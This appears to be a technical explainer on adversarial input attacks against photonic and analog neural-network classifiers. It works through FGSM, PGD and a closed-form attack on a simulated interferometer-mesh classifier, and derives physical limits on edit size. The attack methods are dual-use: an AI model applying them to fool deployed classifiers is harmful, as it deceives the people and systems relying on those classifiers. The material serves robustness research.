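# Adversarial inputs against photonic and analog neural networks with weights fixed in hardware

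## How an input attack works when the weights are fixed in hardware

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as an image, into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of *weights* learned in training, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero.

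A digital chip keeps the weights in memory and fetches them repeatedly as it multiplies, which uses a lot of energy. Photonic and analog neural networks are meant to avoid this by building the weights into a physical object, such as a stack of patterned sheets or a grid of resistors. Light or electric current carries the input through the object, and the output is the product of the input and the weights.

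Neural networks on digital chips are vulnerable to *adversarial inputs*, which someone has deliberately edited so that a classifier gives the wrong class while a person would still give the right one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing such inputs in image classifiers. The attacker changes only the picture, so putting the weights into hardware does not rule out the attack. It does change what the attacker has to know, for reasons that depend on how the hardware multiplies.

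### Multiplying with currents, interference and diffraction

A *crossbar* is a grid of wires with a programmable resistor at each crossing. The conductance of each resistor (how readily it passes current) stores one weight. The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law the current through each resistor is its conductance times the voltage, and by Kirchhoff's current law the currents that meet on a column wire add up. *Low-Rank-Based Approximate Computation with Memristors* (2025) gives the current in column k as

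$$i_k = \sum_{j} g_{j,k}\, b_j$$

where $b_j$ is the voltage on row j and $g_{j,k}$ is the conductance at the crossing of row j and column k.

Suppose there are two inputs and two classes, A and B. Column A has conductances of 30 and 10 microsiemens, column B has 10 and 20, and the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts. Column A then carries 30 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 7 microamps, and column B carries 10 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.1 = 4 microamps. The grid has multiplied a vector by a 2 × 2 matrix in one step. Column A carries 3 microamps more than column B, so the input is classified as A.

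Conductance cannot be negative, so designers usually give positive and negative weights separate resistors and subtract one current from the other. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes an IBM chip that uses four devices per weight, two for each sign. Each device is a speck of phase-change material whose conductance depends on how much of it is crystalline rather than glassy. The chip has 64 crossbars of 256 × 256 weights, about 4.2 million in all. It encodes an input as the length of a voltage pulse.

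Light can do the same job because waves add. Two light waves of amplitude 1 that arrive in step make a wave of amplitude 2, and a detector, which measures the square of the amplitude, registers an intensity of 4. If one arrives half a cycle late, they cancel and the detector registers nothing. A *Mach–Zehnder interferometer (MZI)* uses this effect to control how much light leaves by each of its two exits. It splits and recombines the light from two channels, with an adjustable delay (a *phase* shift) in between that sets the proportions. This multiplies the pair of amplitudes by a 2 × 2 matrix.

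A grid of these, an *MZI mesh*, handles larger matrices. *Photonic Neural Networks and Optics-informed Deep Learning Fundamentals* (2023) gives the number required: N(N − 1)/2 interferometers for any N × N *unitary* matrix, meaning one that moves light between channels without changing the total power. Most weight matrices are not unitary. Shen, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Coherent Nanophotonic Circuits*, got round this with a standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition:

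$$M = U \Sigma V^*$$

U and V* are unitary, so a mesh can carry out each of them. Σ only scales the channels, which the chip does by adding or removing light. Their network recognised four spoken vowels. It needed four 4 × 4 unitary matrices, each with six interferometers and two phases per interferometer, for a total of 48 phase settings. Meshes have grown since then. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) mentions a programmable 64 × 64 mesh from Lightmatter.

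A *diffractive network* has no channels. Lin, Rivenson and colleagues (2018), in *All-Optical Machine Learning Using Diffractive Deep Neural Networks*, 3D-printed five patterned layers, each 8 cm square, and shone terahertz radiation through them. Each point on a layer delays the wave passing through it by a set amount and acts as the source of a new wave, which spreads out and overlaps with waves from neighbouring points before reaching the next layer. Ten detector regions sit behind the last layer, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Training on an ordinary computer sets the delays so that the radiation from a handwritten 3, for example, lands mostly on the region for 3. In simulation, the design classified 91.75% of 10,000 test images correctly.

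Light passing through fixed layers like these obeys a linear equation. The main nonlinearity comes at the end, when the detector squares the amplitude (Hiremath, 2026, *Photonic AI*). Adding layers therefore gives a richer linear transformation rather than the stack of nonlinear steps found in a deep digital network.

### What stays digital

Very few of these systems are optical or analog from end to end. The vowel chip multiplied with light, but Shen and colleagues measured the light after each stage, computed the nonlinear function electronically and fed the result into the next stage. The IBM chip multiplies with currents and then converts them to digital numbers. Digital circuits apply the nonlinear functions and carry the results from one crossbar to another. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) review photonic accelerators in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*. They treat memory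 and the converters between digital and analog signals as part of any realistic system, and find that the converters often use more energy than the optics.

The input image usually starts as a file of digital pixel values, which a converter at the edge of the device turns into voltages or light. An attacker who can change the file can therefore attack the device without knowing any optics, as long as the change survives the conversion.

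### Three meanings of "fixed"

The weights in Lin and colleagues' printed layers are fixed in the strictest sense, because changing one means making a new part. Zhu and colleagues list this as a main limitation of passive diffractive hardware, since a part made for one task can generally do only that task.

In a mesh or a crossbar, an engineer programs the weights and then keeps them fixed. The vowel chip used about 10 milliwatts per modulator to hold its phases, whereas phase-change memory keeps its state without power. The engineer could reprogram either one but seldom wants to in the middle of a job. According to Zhu and colleagues, a processor takes about 1.5 milliseconds just to calculate the phase settings for a 12 × 12 matrix, while light crosses a centimetre-scale chip in under 100 trillionths of a second.

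Security researchers often use "fixed weights" in a weaker sense, to mean that the attacker cannot change the weights. This can be equally true of a digital network on a company's server, so it does not imply anything about how the weights are physically stored. Nor does it imply that the weights are secret, since an attacker may have all of them from a published file and still be unable to change any on the device.

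Weights held in a crossbar can drift during operation, so operators must recalibrate or retrain from time to time (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026, *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*). An input edit that an attacker computes for one set of weights may therefore encounter slightly different weights months later.

Attacks that alter stored weights are a separate subject, although *The Unlikely Hero* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) uses "adversarial attacks" to mean flipping bits in the stored weights of a photonic accelerator. Projected-light attacks are also separate, because they fool an ordinary digital classifier behind a camera by shining a pattern onto a real object, such as a road sign.

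### Measuring an edit

"A person would still give the right class" is hard to put into a formula, so researchers use a distance between the original input x and the edited input x′ instead. Two distances are common, usually with pixel values that run from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

$$\|x-x'\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)^2} \qquad\qquad \|x-x'\|_\infty = \max_i |x_i-x'_i|$$

The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between two images and takes every pixel into account. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one pixel. In a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit, which has 784 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1 on both measures, though a person might well notice it less than the first change. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such distance matches human perception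 perfectly.

The *edit size*, ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to any input value, so it limits the L-infinity distance. For comparison, one step in pixel value in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain why a small edit can have a large effect, using only multiplication and addition. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the score by εmn. With 784 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.05 and an ε of 0.1, the score changes by about 3.9. For the same limit on each pixel, the total effect increases with the number of pixels. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

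The same argument applies whether the hardware adds digital numbers, currents on a column wire, or light amplitudes. In the two-input crossbar above, moving 0.01 volts from the first input to the second cuts class A's lead by 0.3 microamps, so class B wins once the attacker has moved slightly more than 0.1 volts. This large change roughly halves the first input and doubles the second. With hundreds of inputs, the attacker can spread the change so that each input shifts only slightly.

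### Computing the edit

In a network with several layers the attacker cannot simply look up the sign of each weight, but calculus provides a substitute. Training a network requires the gradient of its error with respect to the weights. An attacker holds the weights still and takes the gradient with respect to the input. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses that gradient once:

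$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the original input, y is its correct class and θ is the set of weights. L is the *loss*, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a poor score. The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function reduces each entry in that list to +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by exactly ε. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class computes the loss for that class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

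For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM gives the most damaging edit possible at a given ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier got 1.6% of unedited digits wrong and 99% of digits edited with ε = 0.25. People can still read the edited digits because the images are nearly pure black and white.

A network with nonlinear layers has a gradient that changes as the input moves, so one long step can miss. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many short ones:

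$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The superscript t counts the steps, and α is the length of each step. The set S contains the edits the attacker may make, which here are those that change no pixel by more than ε. Π is the projection, which brings the input back within this limit whenever a step takes it outside. For example, if a pixel started at 0.50, ε is 0.10 and a step takes the pixel to 0.63, the projection returns it to 0.60. In practice, attackers also keep every pixel between 0 and 1.

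In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from up to 100,000 random starting points around a single image and found that nearly all the runs ended at a similar loss. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. PGD has since become a standard test, but the result depends on the attacker having the right gradient.

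### What the attacker knows, and where the edit goes in

In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients from them. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker has only the network's outputs, or trains a substitute network and attacks that. A *transfer attack* uses an input edited to fool one network against another. The advantage of knowing the weights varies. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on small colour photographs, and it kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against black-box and transfer attacks.

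Hardware blurs these categories because the weights the device ended up with differ from the ones the engineer intended. An attacker with the training file can carry out a white-box attack on the digital network, but the same edit used against the device is a transfer attack. The attacker can do better with a model of the device that includes its *non-idealities* (departures from the exact mathematics), or with measurements from the device itself. An attack that uses either to compute the edit is a *hardware-in-the-loop attack*. This is a kind of *adaptive attack*, which is an attack designed with knowledge of the defence or hardware it must beat.

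To check their own chip, Le Gallo and colleagues sent 2,048 random input vectors through each crossbar, measured the outputs and solved for the weights that fitted best. An attacker with the same access could use this method to estimate the weights actually stored on the device. It works because a single crossbar is close to linear and the team could read its outputs directly. Estimating the weights is much harder for someone who sees only the final scores of a deep network.

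An attacker can also estimate the gradient without knowing any weights, by changing each input slightly in turn, rerunning the device, and measuring how much the loss changes. Shen and colleagues proposed this method for training, where it is applied to weights, but it also works for pixels. An image of 784 pixels needs 785 runs per gradient, which need not take long on hardware this fast. The difficulty is that noise in the readings may hide the effect of one small change.

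The attacker's options also depend on where the input is changed. Most experiments change the digital image. An attacker who controls the signal to the *modulators*, which write the input onto the light, has more options. The chip in *Inverse-designed nanophotonic neural network accelerators for ultra-compact optical computing* (2025) has separate controls for the amplitude and phase of its inputs. A grey-scale image supplies only one number per pixel, so changing the phases independently would produce inputs that no image file could. The attacker might also alter the light after the modulators, or the object it comes from. Lin and colleagues used 3D-printed digits as inputs, so an attacker would have had to change the print. The encoder and the noise also limit the attack. Results at different entry points are hard to compare, because an ε of 0.1 in pixel values is a different change from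 0.1 volts or 0.1 radians of phase.

### When the gradient is wrong for the device

Most attacks start from a digital copy of the network, and the copy is never exact. The vowel chip classified 138 of 180 test sounds correctly, while the simulation classified 165 correctly. Lin and colleagues tested their printed network on 50 digits that the simulation had classified correctly, and it matched the simulation on 44 (88%). Printing errors, misalignment and similar flaws apparently changed the answer on the other six without any attack. In crossbars, the programmed conductances vary from device to device, and Ulmann and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot simply train a network once and copy its weights between devices. A change to an input that works on one chip may therefore be less effective on another of the same design.

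Errors in the weights mislead a gradient attack when they reverse the sign of part of the gradient. For example, one input of a crossbar might be meant to have a conductance of 21 microsiemens in column A and 20 in column B. An attacker who wants the output to favor class B over class A will lower that input. If the programming actually left column A at 19, lowering the input favors class A instead. In a single layer this does little harm to the attack, because a small error can reverse the sign only where the two conductances were nearly equal, and those inputs have little effect on which class wins. In a deep network the errors pass through successive layers, and it is hard to predict how much of the gradient will remain correct.

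A converter that rounds its input also complicates the attack, because its output changes in steps and the gradient is exactly zero on the flat part of each step. Making the steps finer takes more power. According to *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026), each extra bit of output resolution takes about four times the power once noise is the limit. An attacker whose copy of the network reproduces the rounding exactly may get a gradient of zero and make no edit. Replacing the steps with a smooth slope makes the copy less accurate but gives the attacker a usable direction, so it can produce a better attack.

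So an attack may fail on a device because the device resists it, or because the attacker had the wrong gradient. Only the first is robustness. Digital networks provide an example of confusing the two. In *defensive distillation*, a second network trains on the output probabilities of a first. This defence cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, which looked like a near-complete solution. Carlini and Wagner then designed stronger attacks that succeeded on 100% of the images, showing that the defence had not removed the adversarial inputs.

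Adversarial inputs can transfer from one digital network to another, which suggests that an attacker can often work from an inexact copy of the hardware network, though this may overstate the attacker's advantage.

 

Goodfellow and colleagues observed that networks with different designs and training data often misclassify the same edited inputs. If an edit can still work on a network with entirely different weights, an error of a few per cent in programming the weights into hardware seems unlikely to stop it, at least for edits that push the input well past the point where the predicted class changes.

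Tests should also account for clean accuracy, the share of unedited inputs that the device classifies correctly. The vowel chip misclassified 42 of 180 sounds without any attack, so comparing its accuracy under attack with that of a simulation that began at 92% would reveal little. A fair test measures how far accuracy drops from the device's own clean accuracy, then repeats the attack using a better model of the device or readings from it. If the new attack succeeds, the earlier one failed because of the attacker's copy. If the new attack also fails, the case for the device is stronger, though an attack can only put an upper limit on robustness, and someone may still find a better attack.

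## Attacking a linear classifier on an interferometer mesh

When a classifier has only one layer of weights, an attacker can solve algebraically for an input edit that fools it. Jiao, Song and Xiang (2022), in *Adversarial attacks on an optical neural network*, simulated such a classifier on a Mach–Zehnder interferometer (MZI) mesh and fooled it by editing its input images. They present this as the first adversarial attack on an MZI mesh. They posted a preprint in April 2022. According to the first author's publication list on Scholat (*焦述铭 Jiao Shuming*), the *IEEE Journal of Selected Topics in Quantum Electronics* published a version that September.

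### One small mesh, reprogrammed 490 times

The classifier computes one score per class by multiplying the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image by a matrix with 10 rows and 784 columns. Each row holds the weights for one class, and each column corresponds to one pixel. The classifier has no second layer and applies no nonlinear function before the scores.

By the N(N − 1)/2 rule, a mesh that handled the whole matrix at once would need 306,936 interferometers for the 784 × 784 unitary matrix alone. Jiao and colleagues instead split each row into 49 groups of 16 weights and arrange each group as a 4 × 4 block, giving 490 blocks for the ten rows. With singular value decomposition, a mesh of 16 interferometers can implement any such block, using six for each of the two unitary matrices and four for the scaling.

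The design has only one such mesh, which processes the blocks in turn with new phase settings for each. According to *Integrated Photonic AI Accelerators under Hardware Security Attacks* (2023), a controller in a typical chip sets a phase by applying a voltage to a tiny heater on one arm of the interferometer.

The mesh accepts four pixel values at a time, so each block takes four passes. All 16 weights in a block belong to the same class, so only one of the four outputs is useful in any pass. The score for a class is the sum of the useful outputs from the 49 blocks in its row. An image therefore takes 1,960 passes. Blocks that combined weights from four classes would need only 588, but this would not change the scores or the attack.

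The phases change 490 times per image, but they follow a schedule that the attacker cannot alter. The mesh multiplies every image by the same 10 × 784 matrix, so the weights are fixed for security purposes.

After training, Jiao and colleagues rescale the weights to lie between 0 and 1, which keeps every score positive. This suits an optical device because a detector measures intensity, which is never negative. The winning class stays the same if every weight gets the same shift and scaling, because adding a constant to all the weights raises all ten scores equally.

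### Solving for the edit

The image is a list of pixel values $x$, and the correct class $k$ has weights $w_k$. The score for that class is the weighted sum $w_k \cdot x$. The rival class $l$, with weights $w_l$, has the second-highest score. The *margin* is the gap between the two scores, $(w_k - w_l)\cdot x$.

The attacker looks for the edited image x′ that minimises

$$a\,(w_k \cdot x') \;-\; b\,(w_l \cdot x') \;+\; g\,|x'-x|^2$$

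The first term lowers the correct class's score and the second raises the rival's. The third penalises the squared L2 distance between the edited image and the original. The coefficients a, b and g weight the three terms, so a larger g gives a smaller edit.

The preprint prints both the formula and its gradient with the two classes swapped. Minimising the printed formula would strengthen the correct class, which contradicts the preprint's description of the terms. Minimising it could hardly have produced the high success rates that Jiao and colleagues report, so the swap is probably a misprint.

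At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each pixel is zero:

$$a\,w_k - b\,w_l + 2g\,(x'-x) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x' = x + \frac{b\,w_l - a\,w_k}{2g}$$

Jiao and colleagues approached this solution iteratively, starting from random pixel values and taking 300 gradient steps with a step length of 0.01. At g = 2, each step removes 4% of the remaining distance to the solution, leaving about five millionths of the initial distance after all 300. At g = 1, about 0.2% is left. The one-line formula therefore describes their edited images almost exactly, as long as nothing restricts the pixel values. In the preprint, they describe no step that keeps the values between 0 and 1.

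They set a = b = 1, which reduces the edit to $(w_l - w_k)/(2g)$. This doesn't depend on the original image, so every handwritten 3 whose second-highest score is for 5 gets the same edit. Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs, so an attacker who knows the weights can prepare 90 edits in advance. For each new image, the attacker then only needs to find out which two classes score highest. Half the edits are the negatives of the other half, because turning a 3 into a 5 takes the opposite change to turning a 5 into a 3.

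The edit reduces the margin by a fixed amount:

$$\text{new margin} = \text{old margin} - \frac{|w_l - w_k|^2}{2g}$$

The attack succeeds on an image whenever the correct class's original margin is smaller than the amount subtracted, which depends on how much the two rows of weights differ.

### A four-pixel example

Take an image with four pixels, x = (0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4), and two classes with weights

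$$w_k = (0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0.5,\ 0.3) \qquad w_l = (0.4,\ 0.6,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The correct class scores 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.25 + 0.12 = 1.11. The rival scores 0.32 + 0.12 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.89, so the margin is 0.22.

The difference $w_l - w_k$ is (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.2), and the squares of its entries add up to 0.54. With g = 2, the edit is a quarter of this difference and lowers the margin by 0.54/4 = 0.135, so the correct class still wins by 0.085. With g = 1, the edit is half the difference and lowers the margin by 0.27, so the rival wins by 0.99 to 0.94. Any g below about 1.23 would have worked. The attacker dims the first pixel, brightens the second and fourth, and leaves the third alone because both classes give it the same weight.

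### The smallest edit that works

The penalty g controls the size of the edit only indirectly. It is more useful to know the smallest edit that brings the two classes level, and for a linear classifier this has an exact answer. An edit r changes the margin by $(w_k - w_l)\cdot r$. For a given L2 length, this change is greatest when r points along the difference between the weights. For a given limit on each pixel, it is greatest when every pixel moves by the full amount in whichever direction helps the rival. The smallest edits are therefore

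$$\text{L2:}\quad \frac{\text{margin}}{\|w_l - w_k\|_2} \qquad\qquad \text{L-infinity:}\quad \frac{\text{margin}}{\|w_l - w_k\|_1}$$

where the L1 norm in the second denominator is the sum of the absolute values. In the example the L2 norm is 0.735 and the L1 norm is 1.2, giving smallest edits of 0.30 and 0.18.

| Edit | Edited image | Largest pixel change | L2 distance | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
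| g = 2 | (0.675, 0.325, 0.5, 0.45) | 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.085 |
| g = 1 | (0.55, 0.45, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.37 | −0.05 |
| Smallest L2 | (0.596, 0.404, 0.5, 0.481) | 0.204 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Smallest L-infinity | (0.617, 0.383, 0.5, 0.583) | 0.183 | 0.32 | 0 |

The last two edits only produce a tie, so the attacker has to go slightly further.

Changes of 0.18 would be easy to see in an image, and adding pixels does not necessarily make them smaller. If the four-pixel pattern were repeated 196 times to fill a 784-pixel image, the margin and the L1 norm of the weight difference would both grow by a factor of 196, and each pixel would still have to change by 0.18. Smaller changes are enough when the margin is small compared with that norm. This is common in pictures of digits because much of the picture is black. A black pixel adds nothing to any class's score, but the attacker can brighten it wherever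 the rival class has the larger weight.

The formulas also show that random noise is much weaker than a calculated edit. If the two classes' weights differ by the same amount at each of 784 pixels, moving every pixel up or down at random typically changes the margin by only 1/28 (1/√784) as much as moving each one in the right direction.

### The runner-up is not always the easiest target

Jiao and colleagues target the class with the second-highest score. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) derive the same smallest-edit formulas for a classifier with many classes in *DeepFool*, a method for finding very small adversarial edits. They divide the margin by the norm for each rival class and target the one with the lowest result, which may not be the runner-up.

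Suppose the four-pixel classifier has a third class with weights (0.3, 1.0, 0.5, 0.4). It scores 0.85, compared with 0.89 for the runner-up, so an attacker has to overcome a larger margin of 0.26. But its weights differ more from those of the correct class, so an edit of the same size can change the score difference more. Reaching the third class takes an L2 edit of 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the runner-up. The penalty method succeeds against the third class at g = 2, where it failed against the runner-up. An attacker who tried all nine incorrect classes might therefore have exceeded the success rates that Jiao and colleagues report without changing g.

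### Results on digits and clothes

Jiao and colleagues tested the attack on two standard sets of small grey-scale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (ten kinds of clothing and accessories). They trained on 10,000 images from each and tested on another 10,000. Accuracy on unaltered images was 91.3% for MNIST and 83.5% for Fashion-MNIST.

They then used g = 2 to attack 200 randomly chosen images from each collection, all of which the classifier had labeled correctly. It mislabeled 84% of the edited digits and 88% of the edited clothes. For example, it labeled a 4 as a 9, a sneaker as a sandal and a pullover as a coat. With only 200 images per collection, the gap between 84% and 88% could easily be due to chance. If those images were typical and the images the classifier already got wrong stayed wrong, accuracy over the whole test set would fall to about 15% on the digits and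 10% on the clothes.

The attack is harder when the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance. Jiao and colleagues tried to turn each image into each of the other nine classes and lowered g to 1, which doubles the edit for any pair of classes. Success still fell to 61.87% on the digits and 50% on the clothes. Most of the nine targets start with lower scores than the runner-up, and the chosen class has to beat every other class as well as the correct one.

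Jiao and colleagues describe the edited images as very similar to the originals, with a little visible noise, and the chosen-class edits as slightly more noticeable. They show examples but report no edit sizes, and g is not a substitute because the same g can be a mild or a severe test depending on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight would leave all the classifications unchanged and double the margins, but it would quadruple the attack's effect on the margin. The smallest-edit formulas avoid this problem because doubling the weights doubles both the margin and the norm.

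They also make it possible to measure robustness without running an attack. An image is safe at edit size ε if its margin over every other class exceeds ε times the L1 norm of the difference between the two classes' weights. Checking this for all 10,000 test images would have given a guaranteed minimum accuracy at any chosen ε. The guarantee would still hold if pixel values were limited, because limits only reduce the attacker's options.

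Goodfellow and colleagues trained a two-class classifier with the same quantity, ε times the L1 norm of the weights, subtracted from the score in the loss, so the classifier learned to be right even after the worst allowed edit. An engineer could train a matrix this way on a computer before programming it into a mesh. If a classifier already fits its training data poorly, this method makes the fit worse.

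### How much of this is about optics?

The attack formula contains only the matrix, the image and three constants, and doesn't use the phases or the singular value decomposition. Jiao and colleagues simulated a mesh that performs the matrix multiplication exactly, so an ordinary computer using the same matrix would make the same errors on the same edited images. They acknowledge that the phenomenon matters for both digital and optical systems and that their analysis extends to other optical classifiers based on matrix multiplication.

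Jiao and colleagues did not run a digital network for comparison, but Goodfellow and colleagues had already attacked a close equivalent, a single-layer digital classifier trained on MNIST. Its error rate was 99.9% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. The success rates are not directly comparable, because Jiao and colleagues give no ε, but linear classifiers were known to have this weakness long before anyone simulated one on a mesh. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear classifier cannot hold its output constant around each training image while giving different outputs for different classes. A network with a nonlinear hidden layer can at least represent such a function, although ordinary training may not find it.

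Jiao and colleagues did not build a mesh or simulate device noise, so a fabricated mesh could behave differently. They also describe the entries of the input and output vectors as light intensities, but an MZI mesh multiplies amplitudes. A built version would have to convert between the two.

More recent simulations include the missing imperfections. *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks* (2026) also divides matrices into 4 × 4 blocks, but limits phases and signals to 8 bits. It adds random phase errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.05, and lets 1% to 15% of a weight leak into its neighbours to model heat spreading across the chip.

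A rough calculation suggests that small random errors would not stop the attack. Suppose the weights of two classes differ by 0.1 at each of the 784 pixels, and the device randomly changes each difference by about 0.02. At g = 2 the attack lowers the margin by 1.96, and the errors typically change that figure by about 0.014, less than 1%. In an image with 100 white pixels and the rest black, the same errors shift the margin by about 0.2 before any attack, so they would reduce clean accuracy more than they would weaken the attack. This assumes that the errors are independent, but in the design of Jiao and colleagues, a lasting flaw in one interferometer would affect all 490 blocks, so the errors might add up instead of cancelling.

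### Meshes with nonlinear layers

In a deeper network, the linear formula can be applied repeatedly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the network with its best linear approximation at the current image and compute the smallest edit that would change the approximation's class. They apply that edit, make a new approximation at the edited image, and repeat until the network's class changes. They then enlarge the total edit by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. The method finds very small edits, but it does not guarantee the smallest possible one.

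On a digital MNIST network with two hidden layers, which misclassified 1.7% of clean images, the average edit's L2 norm was 11% of the image's, compared with 39% for FGSM. Part of the gap comes from running FGSM with one ε for all images, set just high enough to fool the network on 90% of them. Even so, a test that used only FGSM would have made the network look considerably more robust than it was.

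No one appears to have published a comparable input attack on an interferometer mesh with nonlinear layers. Later work on photonic security has mostly focused on attacks against the hardware, such as the bit-flip attacks that Lu and colleagues study. *SecONN* (2024) proposes a way to detect attacks that use heat to cause faults in an optical neural network.

*LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search* uses pytorch-onn, a library that simulates MZI layers, to train networks with several MZI layers and electronic nonlinear functions. The library could also compute the input gradients that an attack needs. Running PGD on such a network with and without the simulated errors would show whether those errors protect it.

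Finding a recent comparison of optical and digital systems under input attack requires looking beyond meshes. *Scalable, Energy-Efficient Optical-Neural Architecture for Multiplexed Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) describes a deepfake detector that combines digital processing with diffractive optics. It was tested with black-box attacks, including transfer attacks and *universal* attacks, which apply a single edit to many inputs. At the largest edit size, the version with the most complex optics was more accurate than a fully digital version. The paper attributes this to the robustness of the optical design. However, the attackers did not have the target's gradients, and their edits may have suited the digital version better. A white-box attack on both versions would help to settle the question.

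## Physical limits on the size of an input edit

The smallest edit that fools a linear classifier depends on its weights. Whatever its weights, a photonic device with no amplifier cannot put out more power than it takes in, so an edit below a certain strength cannot change the class. The encoder, which writes the image onto the light, also restricts which edits can reach the device. An attack can succeed only if the encoder can deliver an edit of at least that strength.

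### The weakest edit that can change the class

A passive, linear, coherent device has no amplifier, and waves in it add by amplitude. It multiplies its input x by a matrix S. The input is a list of complex numbers, one per channel or pixel, whose squared magnitudes add up to the input power. *Mie Optical Computing* (Kleshchenko, Igoshin et al., 2026) gives the condition for passivity as ‖S‖₂ ≤ 1, where ‖S‖₂ is the largest factor by which S can stretch any input vector.

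Detector region k collects power $P_k$, so the field landing there has an L2 norm of √P_k. Suppose that region k is winning and the attacker wants region l to win instead. The attacker adds a field edit δ to the input. Because the device is linear, the edit travels through it as if it were alone, and arrives with some norm a in region k and b in region l. At best it lowers the norm in region k by a and raises the norm in region l by b. Even a tie therefore requires

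$$a + b \;\ge\; \sqrt{P_k} - \sqrt{P_l}$$

The two regions cannot receive more of the edit's power than the attacker sent, so a² + b² ≤ ‖δ‖². For a given total power, a + b is largest when a and b are equal, which makes it at most √2 ‖δ‖. Putting the two together gives

$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{\sqrt{P_k} - \sqrt{P_l}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

With an input power of 1, $P_k$ = 0.10 and $P_l$ = 0.04, the edit must have a norm of at least 0.082. Sent on its own, it would carry 0.7% of the input power. An attacker can reach this minimum on a lossless device if they can set every amplitude and phase. Both regions then have a power of 0.067. This small edit can take 3.3% of the input power away from one region and add 2.7% to the other because it interferes with the light already there.

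No published paper appears to state this bound for an optical classifier, but it is a special case of a known result for digital networks. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain that result using the *Lipschitz constant* L, the most that a network's list of scores can change per unit change in its input. No edit with an L2 norm below margin/(L√2) can change the class. If the scores are the values of √P, which rank the classes in the same order as P, a passive linear device has an L of at most 1, and the bound above follows. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use the same operation in a digital network, where a pooling layer takes the square root of a sum of squares to keep L at 1.

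Incoherent light, such as daylight, has no stable phase, so intensities add and there is no interference to exploit. Each pixel sends some fraction of its power to region k and some fraction to region l. Adding or removing one unit of intensity at a pixel can therefore change $P_k - P_l$ by one unit at most. The attacker's changes in intensity, all counted as positive, must add up to at least

$$\sum_i |\Delta I_i| \;\ge\; P_k - P_l$$

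This too is a short derivation rather than a published result. In the example it comes to 0.06, or 6% of the input power. This 6% is the total change in intensity, while the 0.7% for coherent devices is the power in the field edit, so the two figures don't show that incoherent devices are nine times harder to fool. A field edit with 0.7% of the power can change the intensities of a bright image by as much as 17% in total.

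### Loss, amplifiers and electronics

Optical loss in real devices makes the bound looser than necessary. If a device loses half the power evenly, √P falls by a factor of 1.4 in every region, and so does the edit size guaranteed to be safe. But the attacker's edit shrinks by the same factor, so the device is no easier to fool. Dividing the bound by the device's true ‖S‖₂ corrects for this. The true value has to come from the whole matrix, because the highest transmission seen in a few test inputs is probably too low and would make the guarantee too generous. Brau and colleagues warn of a similar error in digital networks, where a popular method of estimating the gain approaches the true value from below.

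*Restricted Modulation Freedom Enhances Noise Robustness in Coherent Diffractive Optical Networks* (2026) gives a simulated example of why absolute transmission matters little. One diffractive design let through 3.22 times as much random input noise as another but was more robust, because the noise was weaker relative to the clean signal.

A fabricated chip shows roughly how large the bound is in practice. *Inverse-designed nanophotonic neural network accelerators for ultra-compact optical computing* describes a silicon chip that sorts medical images into six classes by sending light to one of six ports. On average, 50.5% of the output power left through the correct port. If the other five ports shared the rest equally and the loss was even, an attacker would need a field edit with at least 7.8% of the input power. If one wrong port received 40% of the output, an edit with 0.3% of the input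 power might be enough. Averages are therefore a poor guide to the images that are easiest to attack.

With that chip, a small digital network compresses each image to 15 numbers before the encoder encodes them in the light. The guaranteed bound applies to those 15 numbers rather than to the pixels. If the digital network can amplify a change in the pixels tenfold, the corresponding bound in pixels is ten times smaller.

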